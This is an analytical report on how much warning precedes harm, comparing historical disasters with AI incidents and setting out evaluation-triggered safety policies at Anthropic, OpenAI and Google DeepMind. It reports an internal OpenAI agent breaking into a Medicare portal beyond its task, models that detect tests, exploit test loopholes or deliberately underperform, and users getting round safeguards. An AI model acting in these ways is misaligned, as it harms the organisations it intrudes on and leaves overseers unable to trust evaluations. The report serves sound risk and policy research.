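| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
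| Services Australia's staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The breach is public | 24 September | 97 |

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Another eight days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. More than three months had passed when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement.

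A test before release could not have prevented this breach, because the agent was already at work inside the company. The only specific warning was its failed attempt to get data from the other institution, apparently during the same task, which left at most hours to respond. Software that halted the agent at the first attempt might have stopped the breach in time, but a person reviewing the records the next day would have been too late.

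The Medicare breach in June was also a precursor of the Hugging Face incident in July, since in both cases a model in internal use at OpenAI entered another organisation's systems. The Hugging Face incident followed 12 to 42 days later, depending on its exact date. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach but discovered it only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs. By contrast, engineers at the manufacturer of the Davis-Besse reactor had at least studied the incident there before the next one happened.

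### Biological misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological weapons, and in July OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that several developers added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

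The evidence since then is mixed. The *Singapore Consensus*, a safety research agenda published in July 2026, reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that people can consistently get round the models' safeguards (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

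Laboratory results are less alarming. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those tested.

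No one has publicly attributed a biological attack to help from AI in the 562 days from the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 to 5 December 2026. If such an attack ever happens, L will be longer than 562 days, but nobody can say by how much. Statisticians call an observation like this censored. They treat a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends the same way, recording that the patient survived at least that long without counting a death or a cure.

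The 2025 warning can't yet be called a false alarm, because the developers didn't say when they expected harm. The 18 months without a biological attack also don't show that the safeguards worked, since such attacks were rare before these models existed and most people would have expected none in that time. An attack attributed to help from these models would confirm the warning. A larger trial could partly refute it by showing that the 2025 models gave novices no real help.

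### How long until anyone can download the ability

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor how they use it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within a day, but no developer could withdraw a model already on thousands of private machines. Defenders therefore need to prepare in the time between a closed model first showing an ability and an open-weight model offering it without the developer's controls.

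Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed models depend on the tests used. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. Its research catalogue, *Open-weight models*, also lists an October 2025 estimate of three months. The gap is longer for hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* estimates six to seven.

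*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, measuring the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open model's weights became public. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable on 4 November 2026, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day gap is the one that matters for preparation time, since people could download a model in early November that matched the score of one a company had first offered in early September.

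| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

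The gap also depends on how reliable the ability has to be. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. On a separate set of 41 software vulnerabilities, the strongest models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, had completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts. Measured by first success, Kimi K3 was therefore at most about three months behind GPT-5.5, but it was still much less reliable than the best models.

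An open-weight model can be dangerous even while it is behind the leading models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each.

If a protective measure takes six months to put in place, and work starts on the day a closed model with a worrying ability goes on sale, the measure would be ready just in time by Barry's estimate. If the ability spread as fast as Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score did, the measure would be about four months late. Developers could give defenders more time by sharing test results with them before release, since, as Raschka notes, developers may reach these scores earlier with private models.

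### How fast abilities grow

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that METR's later results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

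AISI applies the same method to hacking. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a separate study, estimates 5.7 months for models released since 2024 and 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019.

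These differences are large for anyone who wants to predict when a model will cross a dangerous level. If task length doubles every T months, the time it takes to grow from h to H is

t = T × log₂(H ÷ h)

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, could complete 16-minute hacking tasks 80 percent of the time. Eight-hour tasks are 30 times as long, so reaching them would take 4.9 doublings. Models would have needed 39 months for this at the doubling rate AISI estimated in November 2025, or 23 months at the rate it estimated in February 2026. GPT-5.5 came out less than seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded every time on five of AISI's six tasks longer than eight hours.

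This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at hacking, and six tasks are a small sample. Still, a government that had planned around either trend would probably have seen these abilities arrive more than a year earlier than it expected. AISI does not yet know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a single jump or the start of a faster trend. For general ability, Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, scoring higher than an earlier trend would have predicted.

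### Why the signals are hard to read

AISI's task-length measure has nearly reached its limit. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use the test to measure how much further the model's ability extends, and it is building harder tasks.

Even a good test can miss an ability if elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, is weak. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex was given 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that is about ten months of progress,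 so a tester with the smaller token budget would have reported the same ability about ten months late.

A model's abilities can also change between releases. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview before its launch and later received a newer version, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

More money and effort can correct weak elicitation, but they may not help if a model notices that it is being tested. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. By July, the *Singapore Consensus* described such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing. A low score may then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it held back, and evaluators cannot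 tell which from the score alone. Developers also increasingly use AI to run safety evaluations, which makes it harder for people to check the results.

Finally, companies use models before outsiders can test them. In published scores, an ability usually dates from the model's release, although staff may have been using the model for weeks or months by then. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was in internal use and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered it.

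## The cases compared

The AI cases range from a breach that came within hours of its only specific warning to a biological danger that has not yet led to any known attack. The table compares them with the older cases and gives ranges for disputed dates. A negative margin means effective protection was not in place when the harm began.

| Case | Available signal | Recognised signal | Harm onset | Lead time | Response time | Usable margin |
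|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | First of six vapour releases, 1995 or later | Same day, by operators | March 2005 | Up to 10 years | Not known | Negative |
| COVID-19, China | 18 or 27 December 2019 | 27 December 2019 | 23–30 January 2020 | 27–43 days | 21 days | Negative |
| COVID-19, United Kingdom | 31 December 2019 or 30 January 2020 | 5–30 January 2020 | About 16 March 2020 | 46–76 days | 21 days | Negative |
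| 2008 crisis, credit boom | End of 2002 | August 2003 | 9 August 2007 or 15 September 2008 | 4 years 7 months to 5 years 8 months | About a year, once a rule exists | Negative |
| 2008 crisis, market stress | 9 August 2007 | Same day | 15 September 2008 | 403 days | 40 days | Negative |
| Silicon Valley Bank | November 2021 to 8 March 2023 | November 2021, by supervisors | 10 March 2023 | 2 days to 16 months | More than 2 days | Negative |
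| WannaCry | 14 March or 14 April 2017 | 17 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 28–59 days | About 30 days (assumed) | Negative for infected trusts |
| PHP flaws | 2024 or 21 October 2026 | 2026, once an exploit existed | 23 October 2026 | 2 days to about 2 years | 8 days (US federal deadline) | Negative for the hacked firewalls |
| Three Mile Island | August 1974 or 24 September 1977 | 1 November 1977 | 28 March 1979 | 550 days to 4 years 7 months | About 90 days (assumed) | Negative |
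| 737 MAX, second crash | 29 October 2018 | By 7 November 2018 | 10 March 2019 | 132 days | Hours (grounding) to 266 days (software) | Negative |
| Ozone layer | June 1974 | June 1974 | 1980 | About 6 years | About 1 year (Montreal Protocol) | Negative for the Protocol, positive for the US spray-can ban |
| Swine flu | 12 February 1976 | By 13 March 1976 | None | None | 191 days | None (false alarm) |
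| AI-run espionage | Early 2024 or March 2025 | March 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 6–18 months | Weeks (patches) to years (old equipment) | Negative for those breached |
| ChatGPT's flattery | October 2023, or none before release | 27 April 2025 | 24–25 April 2025 | None to 18 months | About 1 day | Negative |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 19 June 2026 | Hours at most | Not known | Negative |
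| Hugging Face | 19 June 2026 (Medicare breach) | After the harm | July 2026 | 12–42 days | Not known | Negative |
| Biological misuse of AI | May 2025 | May 2025 | None so far | More than 562 days, if harm comes | Not known | Open |

### From hours to ten years

The lead times range from two days, for a website owner who first heard of the PHP flaws from the public patch, to as much as ten years at Texas City. The longest is about 1,800 times the shortest, a difference of more than three orders of magnitude. Counting the few hours before the Medicare breach would increase the difference to about four orders of magnitude.

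Harm occurred in 14 of the cases, counting 2008 as one. The median lead time for these is about 17 months using the longest figure for each case, or 37 days using the shortest. Neither median is a sensible forecast for the next technology, because an average of these figures would mostly reflect the choice of cases and dates.

The column of negative margins is also weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the cases are here because they ended in disaster.

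L − R, the time an immediate decision would have left, is more informative. It was 460 days for Three Mile Island, 363 for the market stress of 2007, 25 to 55 for Britain in early 2020, and only 6 to 22 for China. It was negative for the 737 MAX's new software (−134 days) and for a federal agency that needed its full eight days to patch PHP (−6 days). In those two cases, a faster decision could not have made the chosen measure ready in time. Only a different measure, or work begun before the signal, would have helped. Nobody decides instantly, and an institution that tried to would act on many false alarms.

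### A century of late lessons

The largest collection of dated warnings is the European Environment Agency's 2001 report on 14 hazards, from overfishing to hormones in beef. A second volume followed in 2013. According to *About Precaution* (2013), a set of slides from the environmental health network CHE, the two volumes contain 34 case studies. Contributors to the first volume had to say when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what the authorities then did. Four of the hazards show how long the delays could be. Dates in brackets are for earlier, less specific warnings, and delays in brackets are counted from those dates.

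| Hazard | First warning | Early action | Delay | Stronger action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British rules on factory dust | 33 years | 1998–99, British and EU bans | 100–101 years |
| Benzene | 1897 | 1978, makers withdraw it from US consumer products | 81 years | 1987, US workplace limit of 1 part per million | 90 years |
| PCBs | 1937 (1899) | 1972, Swedish ban on open uses | 35 (73) years | 1996, EU directive to eliminate them by 2010 | 59 (97) years |
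| BSE | 1986 (1979) | 1988–89, bans on risky feed and offal | 2–3 (9–10) years | 1996, EU ban on British cattle exports | 10 (17) years |

The choice of dates matters here too. PCBs are industrial chemicals that persist for decades in the environment. The European Environment Agency's *PCBs and the precautionary principle* starts its chronology in 1899, when doctors identified a skin disease in workers who handled chlorinated chemicals, but mass production of PCBs began only in 1929. The rat experiments of 1937 are a fairer starting point. The end date depends just as much on what counts as "effective action". Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that the British dust rules of 1931 led to only two prosecutions before 1969.

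All these delays run from warning to action, so they correspond to D + R in the other cases and cannot stand in for L. For asbestos and benzene, L was zero or less, because the first warnings were reports of people who were already ill. Infante even argues in *Benzene* that the precautionary principle is irrelevant to benzene in the workplace, since the danger was known and employers ignored it. He and a colleague estimated that the last ten years of delay, while industry fought the American limit in court and regulators reworked their risk estimates, would eventually cause 275 deaths from two blood cancers.

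The margin for BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people can catch from infected meat, looks too large if the two intervals are confused. British officials acknowledged the first cattle cases in November 1986, and the main controls were in place three years later. Doctors began to find the human form in 1995, but the patients had caught it long before. By one estimate, Britons ate 30,000 cattle in a late stage of infection between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 alone. R therefore has to include years of incubation, just as R for a lockdown includes the three weeks between infection and death, and the margin is negative for everyone infected before the controls. Dating the harm from the first diagnoses and leaving incubation out of R would put L at about nine years and the margin at plus six.

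Long latency has the same effect for asbestos. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to it, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, so a ban does little to lower the death rate for decades. Even so, a Dutch study that Gee and Greenberg cite estimated that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993.

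The collection cannot show how often warnings are right, because every hazard in it turned out to be real. The European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none it considered sound enough to print. Hansen and Tickner later studied 88 supposed false alarms to fill that gap.

### What goes with a long or short lead time

Lead times differ partly because some harms grow faster than others, and partly because the number of doublings between the level people can detect and the level that does harm varies. At Wuhan's doubling time of 4.1 days, China's lead time was roughly 7 to 10 doublings. The length of hacking task that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every 4.7 months, so the 6 to 18 months before the espionage campaign cover between one and four doublings. On this rough count, AI hacking ability grew far more slowly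 than the epidemic, but testers first noticed it much closer to the level that did harm.

Debt and CFCs both accumulated over years, and both gave about five or six years' notice. Yet Three Mile Island had a long lead time with no build-up at all. Nothing got steadily worse between the two stuck valves. The same failure simply recurred, and the lead time was the wait until it did. Suppose that such failures strike at random, once every 550 days on average. The chance that the next one arrives before a 90-day response is complete is

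1 − e^(−90/550) ≈ 15 percent

Eighteen months without a repeat would not lower that chance for the following 90 days. The same is true of the 737 MAX, where the 132 days between the two crashes depended on when another sensor failed. Lead times of this kind are of little use for predicting how long the next one will be.

The interval between warning and harm shortens when a particular weakness is disclosed to people who can act on it quickly, whether or not they are hostile. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors only wanted their money back, and they reacted within a day. The software cases, which involve adversaries, include some of the briefest warnings in the table, but an adversary alone doesn't make the warning short. The PHP bugs lay unused for two years until someone worked out how to exploit them, and the espionage campaign came at least six months after a published warning about AI hacking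 in general.

Who holds the data affects D more than L. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, Britain's agriculture ministry, which also promoted the farming industry, waited 17 months before telling the government's Chief Medical Officer about BSE. Boeing's 2012 simulator result and the reactor maker's 1978 memos similarly stayed inside the companies. But sharing information did not guarantee action. Inspectors' remarks on asbestos appeared in annual reports that circulated widely among British politicians, and English hospitals received the alert about Windows three days after the patch.

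The most useful distinction for planning is whether the last stage runs much faster than the build-up. It did at Silicon Valley Bank and at Texas City, where anyone who waited for the late signal had almost no time to act on it. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, note that scoring an indicator could exclude the final year before a crisis, because by then it is too late for major preventive steps. They also point out that house price growth tends to slow or reverse as a crisis approaches. An official watching only house prices could therefore mistake the most dangerous moment for a welcome correction.

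COVID-19 does not fit this pattern, because its doubling time stayed roughly constant until people changed their behaviour. ChatGPT's flattery fits none of the patterns. It involved no adversary and no visible build-up, and the harm began with the release.

### What a sound estimate would need

To estimate a real probability distribution of lead times, researchers would have to record the signals first and then track all of them, including those that no harm followed. Drehmann's study of credit comes closest, because it scored every period, whether or not a crisis followed. The American programme for scoring reactor incidents also records events that led to no harm. Both still depend on a small number of disasters. The data of Aldasoro and colleagues include two British banking crises since 1980, so an indicator can catch only 0, 50 or 100 percent of them. A threshold of 9 percentage points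 for the credit gap catches both, and one above 11.5 misses the crisis of 2007.

The second requirement is to handle warnings whose outcome is still open, such as the 2025 biological warning, correctly. Dropping them biases the estimate towards short lead times, because warnings that are quickly followed by harm are resolved first. Counting them as false alarms is also wrong. Survival analysis, the standard method for such censored cases, includes each warning for as long as it has been observed.

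Suppose researchers follow six similar warnings. Three lead to harm, after 3, 8 and 20 months. For the other three, observation ends after 5, 12 and 24 months with no harm so far. Each time harm occurs, the researchers multiply the estimated share still unharmed by the fraction of cases still under observation that avoided harm at that point.

| Months since the warning | Event | Cases still under observation | Estimated share without harm |
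|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Harm | 6 | 5/6 = 83.3% |
| 5 | Observation ends | 5 | 83.3% |
| 8 | Harm | 4 | 83.3% × 3/4 = 62.5% |
| 12 | Observation ends | 3 | 62.5% |
| 20 | Harm | 2 | 62.5% × 1/2 = 31.3% |
| 24 | Observation ends | 1 | 31.3% |

The median lead time is 20 months, when the estimated share of warnings without harm first falls below half. The three completed cases alone would have given a median of 8 months. Both figures are very uncertain because there are only six warnings, but using only completed cases clearly underestimates the lead time.

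Asbestos researchers made this mistake in 1964, when they presented a study of workers from the regulated parts of a Rochdale factory as support for the view that the danger there might have been eliminated. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and few of those workers had spent that long under the improved conditions. Gee and Greenberg describe a cruder version, which they call the "pensioners' party fallacy". Workers in the 1980s pointed to the healthy old colleagues who came to the factory's annual party and overlooked those who had died.

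The calculation assumes that cases that drop out of observation face the same risk as those that remain. That assumption fails when people act on a warning. If they act mainly on the most serious signals and succeed, the cases most likely to end in harm drop out with no harm recorded. For example, if 10 of 20 signals would have led to harm and officials prevent 6 of those harms, the record shows 4 harms and 16 apparent false alarms, which makes the indicator look less reliable than it is.

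A sound estimate therefore also needs to include the harms that action averted, which are the hardest part to measure. Countries that did nothing can serve as a comparison, as they did for swine flu, and models can do so for ozone. Even for a famous public health success, it is hard to tell how much harm was averted. In September 1854, the London authorities removed the handle of a water pump on the advice of the physician John Snow, who had linked the pump to a cholera outbreak that killed about 500 people in ten days. Snow was right about the water, but according to the European Environment Agency, the outbreak was already declining.

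### Why good indicators of rare harms mostly give false alarms

Even a perfect record of past signals would show many false alarms if the harm is rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm H after a signal S:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | no H) × P(no H)]

Suppose that a harm follows in 1 of every 100 periods. An indicator gives a signal before 90 percent of the harms, and also in 10 percent of the periods when nothing follows. In 1,000 periods there will be 10 harms, and the indicator catches 9 of them. It also gives a signal in 99 of the 990 harmless periods. Of the 108 signals, only 9 are right:

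0.9 × 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 percent

The indicator misses only one harm in ten, but eleven in twelve of its warnings are false. An official who has seen five false alarms in a row has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the indicator works. A warning is still quite informative, since it raises the estimated probability of harm from 1 percent to about 8 percent.

Banking crises are less rare, and the credit gap does better. If a crisis follows within three years 7 percent of the time, Drehmann's data imply that about one signal in four is right at a threshold of 10 percentage points, and about one in seven at a threshold of 2. These figures are somewhat generous because Drehmann counted how many crises the gap caught, which is an easier test than whether it gave the right signal in every period before a crisis.

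Catching more harms barely increases the share of signals that are right. If the indicator caught all 10 harms in the first example, 10 of 109 signals would be right, or 9 percent. Cutting false signals from 10 percent of harmless periods to 1 percent, without catching more harms, would raise the share to 48 percent. Adding a second indicator can have a similar effect. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a period in which both give a signal has a 45 percent chance of harm. Aldasoro and colleagues found that combining debt with property prices improved their predictions. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because two indicators with the same weakness can both be wrong at once.

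## AI safety policies triggered by evaluations

The credit gap's thresholds are meant to give banks two to three years to raise capital before a crisis. AI developers who wait for a test result before adding safeguards need a similar margin, because safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic included one in its first safety policy, in 2023, but dropped it a year later, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large it should be.

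### From a test result to a safeguard

An evaluation-triggered policy starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Testing that ability directly would be dangerous, so the developer uses safer and easier tasks. It sets an alert threshold, a score that a model should reach before it has the dangerous capability, and repeats the tests at a set interval. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff check the result, and an executive or committee decides whether to act. The policy names the required measure in advance, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, better protection against theft of the model, or a halt until both are ready.

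Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on "if-then commitments" in 2023, described their general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or development until it does. Companies had already begun to write such policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in 2024.

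Karnofsky's primer describes a range of tests for whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a laboratory and an AI model and see whether they could make one. A safer version uses a harmless organism that is about as hard to work with. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of the AI to learn which steps advice helps with most, then write quick questions about those steps. Most tests in 2024 were some form of quick question. A model that fails them is probably far from dangerous, but passing doesn't show that a model is close to dangerous. Developers therefore have to act on an early, ambiguous warning or run harder tests.

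*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within about a year. If a model passes them, no practical test remains that could show it is safe, so the developer should assume that it may be dangerous. The paper also restricted if-then commitments to safeguards that are costly or need long preparation, since quick and cheap ones can start as soon as a risk seems plausible. This is sensible, but it means that the safeguards that wait for a trigger are the slowest to put in place, and therefore the hardest to complete between an alert and the danger.

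### The policies of three companies

The table compares the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's original framework. OpenAI was still using its 2025 definitions in August 2026. Google DeepMind has revised its framework since 2024, including by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

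| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Thresholds for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels", such as helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
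| Testing | No fixed interval; a risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses for much more capable models | During development and before release | Early warning tests meant to flag a level before a model reaches it |
| What must follow | The company's own safeguard plan; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | A hold on release or development, or extra protocols; safeguards chosen case by case |
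| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Company leaders, who may reject the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | The company |

None of the three policies gives an outsider the power to block a release. Each company can also rewrite its policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened important commitments.

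Anthropic originally promised to pause training and release whenever its safeguards fell behind. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protection is weaker. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

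OpenAI's first framework allowed release only if a model's risk was "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised version permits the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. The second is an exception to the trigger that depends on what the least careful competitor does. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the revision as strengthening the requirements for safeguards.

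### How far below the danger an alert must be

Suppose that a model's ability, measured for example by the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles every d months. It becomes dangerous at level C, and the developer sets the alert threshold k times lower, at C ÷ k. In the worst case, ability passes the alert threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out T months later, at the next test, then spends A months on analysis and a decision, and R months putting safeguards in place. By then ability has grown by a factor of 2^((T + A + R)/d). It is still no higher than C only if

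k ≥ 2^((T + A + R)/d)

This is the usable margin in another form. The lead time L is d × log₂ k, D is at most T + A, and M is at least zero when k meets the condition. The table uses one month for analysis, six months for safeguards, and the ability to complete eight-hour tasks as an illustrative threshold for danger.

| Doubling time | k, testing every 3 months | Alert threshold | k, testing every 6 months |
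|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.7 | 3-hour tasks | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 5.7 | 85-minute tasks | 9.5 |
| 2 months | 32 | 15-minute tasks | 91 |

If the doubling time were two months, the alert would go off for models that can complete only 15-minute tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already reliably complete 16-minute hacking tasks in September 2025. A trigger set that low would be hard to distinguish from a policy of acting in advance, and would cause more false alarms if progress then slowed.

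A smaller k can still work if a test happens to come soon after ability crosses the alert threshold. With a doubling time of four months and k = 4, ability takes eight months to grow from the alert threshold to the dangerous level. Analysis and safeguards take seven months, so the test has to come within a month of the crossing. If the developer tests every three months, there is about a one in three chance of that.

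Anthropic originally allowed a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Its current policy gives a ninefold increase in effective compute a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months, just short of the ten months assumed above. If progress doubled in the policy's sense, so that two years of growth happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the same buffer would last 4.9 months.

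### When the measurement is wrong

The condition assumes that tests measure ability correctly. If they measure only 1/u of it, the alert has to be set a further u times lower. For GPT-5.3 Codex, whose hacking results improved substantially with a larger token budget, u was about 3.4. At a doubling time of four months, k would have to be 19 instead of 5.7. OpenAI's framework allows for one cause of low scores, a model deliberately underperforming, by letting staff use a conservative upper estimate of its ability.

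A sudden jump in capability is worse. If a new model is ten times as capable as the last, capability can go from just below an alert set at k = 5.7 to almost twice the dangerous level. More frequent tests would help only if they caught the model partway through training, and only safeguards that already existed would be ready. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in ability as models grow among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned AI.

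Acceleration breaks the result more gradually. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If ability had been doubling every four months before the acceleration, k would have to rise from 5.7 to 32. It would have to be 9.5 at the low end of METR's range and 181 at the high end. With this much uncertainty about d, nobody can choose a buffer with confidence. This supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its own buffer, although one is still needed.

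*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a fuller model. It simulates how estimates of danger follow the true level over time as evaluators test for more and less dangerous abilities. Testing can fail because the estimates are biased downwards, or because evaluators notice late that a model has crossed a threshold. In the terms used here, bias raises u and late detection raises T + A. The paper traces both failures to uncertainty about how abilities develop and to competition between developers.

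### How long safeguards have taken

The six-month response time, R, is a guess, and the few dated examples suggest that it is too short for the larger measures. Anthropic described its next level of protection, ASL-3, in September 2023. Its policy history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in October 2024 its teams were still developing and building the filters and monitoring for ASL-3. The protections took effect with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 20 months after the first description and seven months after the October 2024 progress report. Anthropic might have gone faster in an emergency, so neither figure is a firm minimum. With a four-month doubling time, T = 3 and A = 1, a seven-month response requires k = 6.7 and a 20-month response requires k = 64.

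A smaller project took about as long as the shorter of those estimates. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat all the outsiders the company pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, after 229 days and almost three months ahead of its target.

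A company can restrict its own work much faster than it can build new protection, which takes many months. In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it had not yet released, and found large gains in hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the results came in over a few days. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The next day it announced stricter security controls and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. For this measure, A was a few days and R was about a day.

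A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that check for chemical and biological misuse, according to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). R therefore does not always end when a safeguard is finished, and developers need to keep testing their safeguards as well as their models.

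### Do companies act on the results?

The Astra decision is a good example of a trigger that partly worked. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. The halt arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, not that Astra had reached it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stricter safeguards after their tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, which is stronger evidence that triggers can change what companies do.

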